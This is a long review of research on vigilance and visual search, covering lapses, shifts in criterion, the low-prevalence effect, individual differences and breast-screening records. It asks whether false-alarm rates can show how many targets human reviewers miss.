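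Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. These participants reported which way an arrow pointed, but pressed another key if the arrow was slightly higher or lower than usual. Their sensitivity did not change. The researchers suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had lost sensitivity because they had to remember the standard gap and their memory of it became less exact. This explanation is close to Parasuraman's idea about memory load.

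*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment that found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. In it, 356 people again compared the gap between two marks with a standard. The pairs of marks appeared 40 times a minute against a flickering background, conditions the researchers chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a faulty model.

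Gyles and colleagues extended the approach to judgements about numbers, in the task described earlier. The 180 people in the analysis imagined they were watching a computer network for attacks. A new set of four numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and one in five sets represented an attack.

| Study | People | Criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Stricter | Lower | More |
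| *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* | 129 | Stricter | Weak evidence of a loss | More |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Stricter | No change | More |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | Stricter | Evidence against a loss | More |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | No change | Slightly higher | More |

Lapses are the only change that all five studies found, but a supervisor may see almost no sign of them in the false alarms. In the number task, lapses rose from about 5 percent of items in the first four minutes to about 7 percent in the last four, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each fell by only about 1 percentage point, too little to rule out chance.

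Gyles and colleagues used their model to work out the effect of each change by itself. The extra lapses and a change in how people guessed would have lowered hits by 1.4 points and false alarms by 0.4. People also became a little better at estimating the average of the numbers, which would have raised hits by 1 point and lowered false alarms by 0.9. So the small drop in false alarms came more from better estimates than from the changes in lapses and guessing.

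In this task too, people often guessed that there was an attack when they lapsed. They did so 70 percent of the time at first and 56 percent at the end, while their overall false-alarm rate was about 30 percent. A lapse was therefore more likely than an attentive judgement to produce a false alarm. The high share of attacks, and a practice session in which half of the sets were attacks, may have encouraged people to guess this way.

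The steady criterion is the most unusual result in the table. Gyles and colleagues think it has to do with the instructions, which told people that normal activity usually produced values below 500 and attacks usually produced values above it. A number is easier to remember than a brightness or a length. If they are right, reviewers with an explicit written standard might shift their criterion less during a watch, and their false alarms might fall less too.

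### An answer for every image

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht addressed the shortage of false alarms by recommending a task in which a stream of images appears on a screen, most for 800 milliseconds and about a tenth for 1,120. The observer responds to the longer ones. Detections start to fall within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one session and collect more data. Observers normally raise few false alarms in this task too, but Skinner and Giesbrecht suggested that changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of targets could encourage more.

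Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) reported their laboratory's first results in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*. They tested 56 people on images, of which 10, 15 or 20 percent were targets. Over time, detections and d' fell and the criterion rose.

A second experiment, reported in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), asked people to judge every image as "short" or "long". This removed an ambiguity in the first experiment, where people responded only to targets, so a missing response could mean either that they judged the image short or that they weren't looking. Hits and false alarms fell together over successive blocks of about five minutes. The criterion rose, and d' did not change reliably. People also left more images unanswered as time went on, but the researchers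 concluded that this did not cause the change in criterion.

Lapses could explain why d' fell in the 2025 experiment but not in the 2026 one. When people respond only to targets, silent lapses lower the calculated d' and raise the calculated c, as happened in 2025. When every image needs an answer, a lapse is more likely to leave a missing response, so the analyst can distinguish it from a miss. Other differences might also explain the result, since the images in the 2026 experiment stayed on the screen about twice as long and the difference between short and long ones was proportionally smaller.

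When reviewers must record a verdict on every item, including the harmless ones, a supervisor can count missing answers as well as false alarms. The number of missing answers indicates inattention only if inattentive reviewers leave blanks instead of repeatedly answering "absent".

### When responding is the default

Some attention tests reverse the usual arrangement by having people respond to the common items and withhold their response to the rare ones. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which Robertson and colleagues introduced in 1997, people see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The gradual-onset continuous performance task works the same way with photographs that gradually fade into each other, where the person might press for every city and hold back for the occasional mountain.

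In the SART, people press a key for every digit except 3, so pressing at a 3 is a false alarm if a key press counts as a report. Researchers usually call these false alarms commission errors and read them as signs of inattention, because someone who daydreams during the task keeps pressing out of habit, even at a 3. On Mackworth's clock, by contrast, someone who daydreams does nothing and so raises no false alarms.

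The lapse formula given earlier covers both cases. During lapses, people respond to almost no items on the clock and almost all items in the SART. Suppose a person lapses on a tenth of the items. If their false-alarm rate on the clock is 5 percent when attentive, lapses lower their overall rate to 4.5 percent. If they wrongly press at 20 percent of the 3s in the SART when attentive, lapses raise their overall rate to 28 percent.

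The errors also move in the opposite direction over time. In a 12-minute version of the gradual-onset task that used faces instead of scenes, 29 adults pressed at about 20 percent of the faces that called for no response, and this rate rose by about 1.2 percentage points a minute. They failed to press for only about 1 percent of the other faces, and that rate did not change significantly.

Some evidence suggests that commission errors reflect attention. Klein and Feltmate report that people who made more of these errors on the SART also reported more everyday slips, and that patients with brain injuries made more of them than healthy people. Critics reply that the tasks also measure how well people can stop a habitual movement. *Beyond detection rate* makes this objection and adds that versions in which people respond only rarely do not produce a robust decrement. Klein and Feltmate also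 cite work by Bedi and colleagues, who linked SART errors to a liberal criterion and thought the digits were too easy to tell apart to test vigilance well.

Robertson's group also claimed that performance declines during any long vigilance task because people become mindless. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this by measuring workload and stress in a traditional vigilance task and in a version where responding was the default. They concluded that the decline comes from the limits of effortful attention instead.

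To interpret a reviewer's false alarms, a supervisor first needs to know whether the reviewer passes or flags items by default.

### Reading false alarms within one watch

When people normally let items through, a clear fall in one person's false alarms during a watch is reasonable evidence that they have become less willing to report. In the laboratory, detections have usually fallen too, but Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 experiment showed that the two don't always fall together. In breast screening, false alarms fall while detection holds steady. Most of the laboratory results are also group averages, and both rates can fall in a group even if the people whose false alarms fell the most were not the ones who lost the most detections.

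Some of the fall in false alarms may come from people learning how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which found that observers tend to report more targets than there are at first, and that the number of reports falls towards the number of targets as the watch goes on. If learning is the main cause, false alarms should drop more among newcomers than among experienced staff, who already know roughly how many targets to expect. The same drop would then be more worrying in an experienced reviewer.

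The false-alarm rate does not show which remedy to try. Someone who has become too strict about reporting signals might need a reminder of how serious a miss is, while someone whose attention keeps lapsing might need a rest. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

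A steady false-alarm rate is even weaker evidence. The rate may have been close to zero from the start, there may be too few lapses to change it noticeably, as in the number task, or there may be too few items to detect a change. In the earlier example, detecting a stricter criterion took about 340 target-free items before the change and another 340 after it. At 30 items a minute, as in Parasuraman's faster condition, each set would take about 11 minutes. A reviewer who spends a minute on each item would need nearly six hours per set, so the watch would end before the supervisor could detect the change.

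## Laboratory searches for rare targets: when both rates move together

A change in false alarms is hard to detect within one watch, but experimenters can compare whole conditions, such as sessions with many targets and sessions with few. In visual search, when targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Researchers call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

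### More misses as targets become rarer

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search artificial images of baggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, about 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In many real searches, targets are that rare or rarer. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

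People raised hardly any false alarms in that experiment. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports both false-alarm and miss rates for a similar task, in which people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, and fruit and vegetables. The table gives the results for ten people who could not change an answer after giving it. The d' and c values come from applying the earlier formulas to the group's average rates.

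| Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d' | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity looks constant while the criterion rises at each step, as expected if rarity only makes people stricter. The false-alarm rate fell by more than 90 percent, but the ten people together made only 7 false alarms in 1,000 target-free images, 4 in 1,800 and 6 in 9,800. The average person made fewer than one false alarm in each condition, so nobody could have seen the change in an individual's record. With so few false alarms, the nearly perfect match in d' is also partly luck.

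Another ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they used it almost entirely to correct misses. Their miss rates fell from 8, 19 and 27 percent before the corrections to 4, 10 and 10 percent afterwards. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare targets but pressed the "absent" key out of habit, and that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Ten people are too few to establish that, and even the corrected miss rate more than doubled as targets became rarer. In later experiments with harder searches, the option to correct mistakes reduced the effect of prevalence but did not remove it. Habit probably still explains some of the misses. Someone who answers "absent" out of habit raises no false alarms, just like someone who lapses silently.

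Very common targets have the opposite effect. Wolfe and Van Wert found that when 98 percent of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, people became more willing to report one and raised more false alarms (quoted in Schneier, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*).

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a low-prevalence condition, where 1 to 30 percent of images contained targets, and a medium-prevalence condition, where 40 to 60 percent did. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between people.

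For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95 percent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative value means that people were stricter at low prevalence. If criteria follow a normal distribution, the average person at low prevalence was stricter than about 96 percent of people at medium prevalence. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, 95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

These figures don't show how many more targets people missed, because that depends on how much criteria vary between people. Suppose the criterion has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, and someone with d' = 2 starts with a neutral criterion (c = 0). A shift of 1.8 standard deviations would lower their hit rate from 84 to 68 percent and their false-alarm rate from 16 to 6 percent.

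The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback on accuracy after every image than in studies that gave none, with a difference in g of 0.97 (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Feedback after a block of images made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication. The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence between the two conditions. Caruso and colleagues had predicted both results, but these were the only significant results among 24 tests, and chance alone would produce about one. The feedback result would be fairly weak evidence without the direct experiments that support it.

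Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had already found, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. They also calculated that a new study should find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, which would still mean that people are stricter at low prevalence. But that range comes from the same published studies, so selective publication would distort it as well. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because they lacked enough data. It seems safe to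 conclude that people become stricter when targets are rare, but the size of the shift remains uncertain.

The change in sensitivity also varied between studies. The expected range for a new study runs from −0.66 to 0.92, which includes both clear losses and clear gains. In a particular workplace, a change in prevalence could therefore come with a change in sensitivity, and false alarms would then be a poorer guide to detections. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent, as in breast screening.

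### Making people readier to report

If people miss rare targets because they have become too reluctant to report them, then making them less reluctant should raise both hits and false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. For that remedy, the researchers inserted bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, into long stretches in which targets were rare and there was no feedback.

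Caruso and colleagues explain that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, and that this expectation lasted into the stretches that followed. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* suggests showing airport screeners planted threat images in similar short bursts, spaced apart, but cautions that the images may not look real enough to change what screeners expect.

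Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, tried to change people's beliefs about their own errors instead. They suspected that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. The table shows what this would mean for someone with d' = 2 who examines 1,000 images.

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
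|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79 | 79 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 39 | 39 | 39% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 12 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% |

People did not work this way in the tool search, where misses outnumbered false alarms by roughly ten to one. The ten participants made 100 misses and 7 false alarms when half of the images had a target, 38 and 4 at 10 percent prevalence, and 62 and 6 at 2 percent. A supervisor who counted the false alarms and assumed an equal number of misses would have overlooked about nine tenths of the misses.

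Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback on 20 percent of the displays without a target, to make them believe they were missing more targets. People then missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, which might have contributed, but the cancer-search experiment with made-up feedback, described earlier, produced the same pattern without points. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, doubt that false feedback would keep working once people knew it was unreliable.

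More false alarms can therefore be a sign of better detection, but false alarms can increase much more than detections do. Suppose a burst of common targets lowers the criterion of the person in the last row of the table from about 1.25 to 0.5. In 1,000 images with 20 targets, the person would find 14 targets instead of 8 but raise 65 false alarms instead of 12, or about nine more for each extra target found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome it is to check a report and how serious it is to miss a target.

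Detection does not always improve when false alarms rise. In a second experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants received false feedback about both their misses and their false alarms. The researchers had hoped to reduce both, but false alarms rose and misses did not fall. A manager who looked only at false alarms would have thought that this feedback had worked as well as the feedback about misses.

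### When rarity makes people report more freely

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict the low-prevalence effect. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Much the same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change, because the category seemed to expand as its members became rarer.

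Lyu and colleagues found that feedback can determine which effect occurs. In their version, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only a tenth of the next 400 did. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback after every dot, and more if they received none. Sensitivity changed little. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback session first did not become more liberal in the later session without it.

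The proposed explanation is that people keep track of how often they answer "yes" and, if they get feedback, of their errors. Without feedback, people who notice they are answering "yes" less often may suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by saying "yes" more readily. With feedback, they see that more of their errors are false alarms, since most items are now harmless, and they become stricter to avoid them.

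Hits and false alarms still move together under concept change. Someone who calls more of the ambiguous dots blue will correctly identify more blue dots and mislabel more purple ones. But concept change undermines the assumption that people are always less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Two teams that see the same share of targets could differ in their false alarms because only one receives feedback.

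In visual search without feedback, the false-alarm rate can change without a matching change in the miss rate. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to look for a T among Ls when targets were in 80 or 20 percent of the displays. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when targets were rarer. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms at the lower prevalence. One possible reason is that people who are readier to call something a T will still miss a T they haven't looked at, but may mistake an L for a T.

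Feedback may matter mainly because it tells people how rare the targets are. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large low-prevalence effect, but they announced the prevalence before each set of images and warned people that targets would be scarce. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which professional fingerprint examiners showed the usual low-prevalence effect with feedback but not without it.

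Few workplaces fit either condition exactly. Baggage screeners know that threats are rare, and they learn about their false alarms but not about most of their misses. If the explanation above is right, this one-sided feedback should make them less willing to report a threat. However, Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how incomplete or delayed feedback affects the criterion.

### Continuous search

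In some searches, people monitor one changing scene instead of a series of separate images. A lifeguard, for example, watches many swimmers at once and responds only if one is in trouble. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, imitated this with 35 disks that kept changing colour. Participants had to press a key whenever a disk turned green, and it stayed green for two seconds. One 15-minute session had 60 targets and the other had 10.

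Participants missed targets about 7 percentage points more often when targets were rare, but the number of false alarms did not change. The data were nearly four times as likely if prevalence had no effect on false alarms as if it had one. In a later experiment with rotating bars, participants missed rare targets about 8 points more often, again with no significant change in false alarms, although the evidence for no change was weaker. They noticed occasional screen flashes just as well when targets were rare, so a general loss of alertness doesn't seem to explain the misses.

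Chan and Chan offer three possible reasons why the false alarms stayed the same. The first is that there were few of them, about four per session in the experiment with disks, and some may have been accidental key presses.

The second is that they counted false alarms instead of calculating a rate. A session with fewer targets has more time without any target on the screen, so the same count implies a lower rate. This effect seems too small to explain the result. Excluding the time during which a key press would have been a hit, the session with 10 targets had only about 20 percent more target-free time, which would make the rate about 17 percent lower. In the equal-variance model, a criterion strict enough to lower hits from about 91 to 84 percent, the drop in the experiment with disks, would reduce a false-alarm rate this low by more than half.

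The third reason is that nobody had to guess. In an ordinary search experiment, people must answer "present" or "absent" for each image, and some say "present" without having found anything because they think a target is likely. Schwark and colleagues had shown this in another experiment by asking people to click on the target if they could find it and to press a separate button if they only believed it was there. Most false alarms were presses of that button. If that is typical, false alarms may be less informative about people who wait for something to happen than about people who must judge every item.

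Chan and Chan describe another continuous-search experiment, by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, in which false alarms varied with target prevalence but misses did not. People watched 108 changing squares, some of which came close to the target colour without reaching it. The false-alarm rate was about 60 percent when targets were rare and about 20 percent when they were common. Chan and Chan suspect that people who saw few targets had less chance to learn how targets differed from near-matches. If so, the extra false alarms reflected a poorer ability to tell the two apart, not a greater readiness to report targets.

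Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, also found more errors with rare targets, and tested a remedy inspired by lifeguarding. Half of their participants had the extra task of responding to a red circle that flashed occasionally. The extra task narrowed the gap between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

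### Comparing conditions by their false alarms

False-alarm and detection rates rise and fall together between two conditions when the main difference is how much evidence people require before reporting a target. It is reasonable to expect this if a manager has changed the instructions or feedback, or if targets have become rarer and people know it. But false alarms can rise with no gain in detection if harmless items have come to look more like targets, or if people have had less practice telling them apart. If most false alarms are accidental key presses, their rate may not change when people start to miss more targets.

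Even when the criterion changes, it may change for only some kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Chan and Chan found a smaller difference when participants watched for two kinds of target in the same session, 60 of one and 10 of the other. The miss rate was about 12 percentage points higher for whichever kind was rarer. Participants had a separate key for each kind, so the researchers could count false alarms for each, but even these separate counts did not indicate which kind participants missed more often.

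## Differences between people: do those who raise more false alarms find more targets?

People who raised more false alarms found fewer targets in most of the few laboratory samples that allow a direct comparison. The relationship is moderate, and a few careless or confused participants may account for part of it.

### Better searchers raise fewer false alarms

In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker studied who is good at spotting rare targets. In their experiment, 141 students looked for a T among 24 letters. Half of the displays in one set contained a T, and a tenth of those in another set did. The students then took short tests of memory, attention and personality. When targets were rare, the average student found only 40 percent of them and raised about one false alarm in 243 target-free displays.

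Students who did better when targets were common also did better when targets were rare (r = 0.67), and they raised fewer false alarms in the rare-target search (r = −0.32). Those who could hold more in visual working memory also raised slightly fewer (r = −0.17). Peltier and Becker concluded that the better students were more sensitive, not just more willing to report a target.

"Better" here means a higher accuracy score, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it doesn't measure detection alone. This hardly matters in the rare-target search, where the standard deviation was about 21 percentage points for hit rates and less than 1 for false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates varied more in the common-target search. A student who pressed "present" carelessly in both searches would get a lower score in one and more false alarms in the other, which would make the correlation between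 the two negative. But such carelessness cannot explain all of the −0.32. Even if false-alarm rates in the two searches matched perfectly and were unrelated to hit rates, including false alarms in the score would produce a correlation of only about −0.2.

A second experiment gave similar results. Peltier (2017), in *An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance*, asked 134 students to search pictures of 16 objects for a gun, a crossbow or a bomb. Students who did better when these targets were common tended to raise fewer false alarms when the targets were rare (r = −0.41). The same was true of students who did better on the letter search (r = −0.25) or had more working memory (r = −0.26).

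Peltier also tracked the eyes of 69 of these students. Those who more often looked back at objects made fewer recognition errors, in which they looked straight at a target but failed to recognise it (r = −0.40). Peltier suggests that second looks may also prevent false alarms, which would help explain why some people both find more targets and raise fewer false alarms. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance and sources of errors*, Peltier and Becker (2020) report that people with more working memory made fewer recognition errors, while people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) less often failed to look at the target.

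### The correlation between hits and false alarms

These results still do not show whether the students who raised more false alarms found fewer targets. In the letter experiment, the common-target score correlated at 0.67 with rare-target accuracy and at −0.32 with rare-target false alarms. Given those two figures, the correlation between rare-target accuracy and false alarms could be anywhere from −0.9 to +0.5.

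Neither the article nor the dissertation gives the correlation between hits and false alarms, but both give standard errors from which one can estimate it. If H is a person's hit rate and F their false-alarm rate, then

Var(H − F) = Var(H) + Var(F) − 2 × Cov(H, F)

If accuracy (H − F) varies more between people than it would if hits and false alarms were unrelated, the covariance must be negative. In the common-target letter search, the standard errors were 0.016 for hits, 0.004 for false alarms and 0.018 for accuracy. All three come from the same 141 people, so they are in the same proportion as the standard deviations, and the correlation is

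r = (0.016² + 0.004² − 0.018²) / (2 × 0.016 × 0.004) ≈ −0.4

The published figures are rounded, so the value in this sample could be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.8.

*Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns* (de Morais, Pinho and colleagues, 2024) reports the correlation between false alarms and detections for one vigilance experiment, a version of Mackworth's clock test. The 44 participants watched a clock hand for about eight minutes and pressed a key when it jumped farther than usual. Those who made more false reports detected fewer of the longer jumps.

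| Task | People | Correlation between hits and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clock test (de Morais and colleagues) | 44 | −0.68 |
| Letter search, common targets | 141 | About −0.4 (rounding allows −0.1 to −0.8) |
| Baggage pictures, rare targets | 134 | About −0.4 (rounding allows −0.1 to −0.8) |
| Baggage pictures, common targets | 134 | About 0.1 (rounding allows −0.3 to 0.5) |

The published figures for the rare-target letter search are too coarse for this calculation, because false-alarm rates varied so little.

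The clock test may overstate the relationship. It used counts instead of rates, and people who responded more slowly made more errors of both kinds. If the program treated a late key press as a false report, a single slow response would have counted as both a miss and a false report. Unlike in an ordinary vigilance task, people also received feedback on every response, and some worked out a hidden pattern in the later jumps.

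The rare-target baggage result is weak for a different reason, because a few students may account for the correlation. False-alarm rates averaged about 1 percent, but their standard deviation was more than four times as large. Five students with false-alarm rates of 25 percent and 129 with none would give about the same mean and standard deviation. If the real data were like that, the correlation would mainly reflect a few students who misunderstood the task or pressed keys carelessly, and it would reveal little about the rest.

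Researchers often remove people with few hits and many false alarms before they analyse their data. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) excluded 29 people from its largest experiment who had a higher false-alarm rate than hit rate. Such exclusions weaken a negative correlation between false alarms and hits. A supervisor may want to find these people, and a very high false-alarm rate is a good way to do it, but small differences in false alarms among the remaining reviewers may not mean anything.

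### When detection differs and false alarms do not

False alarms seem to be a poorer guide to how well people sustain attention. The students in the letter experiment also did a 15-minute vigilance task, pressing a key whenever an X followed an A. Their vigilance score was the change in performance from the first quarter of the task to the last. Students whose performance held up better were more accurate in the rare-target search (r = 0.29), but the score was almost unrelated to their false alarms (r = 0.05). The time students spent on target-free displays was much more strongly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.79).

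The shortage of false alarms may explain part of the difference. If every student had the same underlying false-alarm rate, chance alone would have left almost four in ten with no false alarms in the rare-target search. Such scores can hardly correlate strongly with any other measure. Peltier checked the reliability of hit rates in the second experiment and found it acceptable, but did not do the same for false alarms.

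A questionnaire about everyday absent-mindedness gave a similar result. In *Subjective assessments of cognition and affect and their relationship with objective performance*, Goodhew and Edwards tested 205 people in one experiment and 200 in another, with targets on 16 of 400 displays. People who reported more everyday slips, such as forgetting what they had gone to the shops to buy, found fewer targets (correlations of −0.26 and −0.20). Reported slips did not reliably predict errors on target-free displays, but people averaged fewer than one such error each. As in the letter experiment, people who took longer over target-free displays found more targets (correlations of 0.58 and 0.69).

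Groups of people can also differ in detection without differing noticeably in false alarms. *Assessing the Three Attentional Networks and Vigilance in the Adolescence Stages* compared 182 adolescents in three age groups. The youngest group detected fewer targets in a vigilance task than the two older groups, but the groups' false-alarm rates did not differ significantly.

### Tests and training for baggage screeners

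X-ray interpretation tests usually contain as many harmless bags as dangerous ones, so they produce enough false alarms to measure. *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening* (Schwaninger, 2004) describes a test that 284 applicants for screening jobs took. They saw 256 X-ray images for four seconds each and decided whether each bag contained a gun or a knife. Their scores differed widely. In a separate analysis, scores on this test correlated at more than 0.5 with how well people detected threat images planted in their work.

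The test score, A', combines hits and false alarms. The result therefore suggests that a test that penalises false alarms can help predict detection at work, but it does not suggest that false alarms alone would predict it.

Hofer and Schwaninger provide more indirect evidence. Among the 62 people in their bomb-detection test, the hit rate correlated with d' at between 0.74 and 0.78, both before and after training. Because d' is calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, this correlation partly reflects how the two rates are related. If their z-scores varied equally between people, the correlation between those z-scores would be roughly −0.1 to −0.2. It would be more negative if false alarms varied more than hits, and could be positive if they varied clearly less. It therefore remains unknown whether the people who raised more false alarms found more bombs or fewer.

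Training can lower false alarms without making people more reluctant to report. Research on X-Ray Tutor, the program these 62 people used, found that training improved their ability to detect threats by reducing false alarms. They learned to tell threats from harmless objects that look similar.

Feedback sometimes improves both hit and false-alarm rates. In experiments by Robison and colleagues, people saw a character for a fraction of a second and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Some received an accuracy score after each block of 90 characters. Among 595 people, those who received scores had a hit rate about 6 percentage points higher and a false-alarm rate about 1 point lower. In a second experiment with 99 people, the difference in hit rates was about 13 points, but false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. In a third experiment, with 281 students at a more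 selective university, feedback had no reliable effect on either rate.

In the same research, people with higher fluid intelligence found more targets and raised slightly fewer false alarms, which is more evidence that ability affects the two rates in opposite directions. The researchers have published their data, as have Goodhew and Edwards, so anyone could calculate the correlation between hits and false alarms in these larger samples.

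### What a negative correlation implies

Hits and false alarms correlate negatively when the criterion's standard deviation is less than half that of d', according to the covariance formula given earlier. A correlation of −0.4 would fit a criterion whose standard deviation is about a third that of d'. This is plausible for student volunteers, who differ in ability and effort and have had only a few minutes of practice. Professional reviewers have been selected and trained, so they may differ less in skill, and the correlation among them could be weaker or even positive.

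However, the formula treats each display as a single judgement, while people also differ in how long they search. Quitting early lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so these differences should push the correlation upwards, which makes the negative correlation more surprising. The second looks that Peltier observed and guessing may both have the opposite effect. People who give up early and then guess "present" will have few hits and many false alarms.

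Even a correlation of −0.4 is a weak basis for ranking people. If false-alarm rates and hit rates followed normal distributions, then of two randomly chosen people, the one with fewer false alarms would have the higher hit rate about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. By the same calculation, of two students in the letter experiment, the one who spent longer on target-free displays would be more accurate about 79 percent of the time.

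People may also rank differently from one task to another. Clarke, Irons and colleagues (2020), in *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks*, gave 64 people three search tasks. People's performance was stable within each task but did not predict their performance in the other two. Peltier's letter search helped predict accuracy with the baggage pictures, but much less than a search for the same baggage targets when they appeared more often.

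### One person's bad day

Even if people who raise fewer false alarms tend to find more targets, a given person won't necessarily find more targets on days when they raise fewer false alarms, as the earlier example of a skilled and a weaker reviewer showed. People differ in eyesight, skill and understanding of the task, which change little from day to day. A person's bad days are more likely to come from tiredness, distraction or a change in how much evidence they want before reporting something.

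Suppose one reviewer usually raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless items and another on 10 percent. If false-alarm rates and detection rates are negatively correlated across their workforce, this is some evidence that the first reviewer finds more targets. Now suppose the first reviewer's rate drops to 3 percent one Friday. If they became stricter or had lapses of attention in which they raised no alarms, they missed more targets than usual that day, even though the correlation between reviewers would suggest that they did especially well.

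The opposite change can also be misleading. Hofer and Schwaninger describe how, on the day after the September 11, 2001 attacks, many airport screeners judged bags dangerous at the slightest doubt. Such a shift in criterion raises both hits and false alarms, but someone who knew only that screeners with more false alarms tend to be worse would have concluded from the extra false alarms that detection had fallen.

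Even an average change over time may not hold for every individual. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* reports a test of this in 25 people. In one version of the task, performance fell during the watch both on average and in 24 of the 25 people. But a correlation between people's overall scores doesn't show how any one person changes. To learn whether a particular reviewer's false alarms predict missed targets, a supervisor would need to measure that reviewer's hits and false alarms on many days.

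## Breast-screening records: false alarms fall while detection holds

Breast-screening programmes can measure both false alarms and misses in everyday work. They count every recall, and further tests show whether the woman had cancer. In England, Norway and the Netherlands, two people read each mammogram, so one may catch a cancer that the other misses. A cancer that both miss may appear later as an interval cancer. False alarms are also plentiful. The main English study includes about 41,600, whereas most laboratory participants raise only a handful.

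Not every interval cancer is a miss, as RIVM's *National evaluation of breast cancer screening in the Netherlands 2023* (2026) notes. For *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, radiologists reviewed the mammograms taken before 1,012 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 235 of the cancers and found minimal signs of another 174. The remaining 603 were either new or invisible on a mammogram. Counting interval cancers therefore overstates misses at least twofold, but the count should still rise if readers start to miss more.

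### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used data from a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres. The trial tested whether two readers find more cancers if the second works through a batch in the opposite order, so that they do not tire at the same point. Reversing the order made no difference to detection, but the trial recorded in detail how people read mammograms.

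The 2024 analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. According to Diagnostic Imaging, 186 of the readers were radiologists, 143 were radiographers in advanced roles and 31 were breast clinicians. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years.

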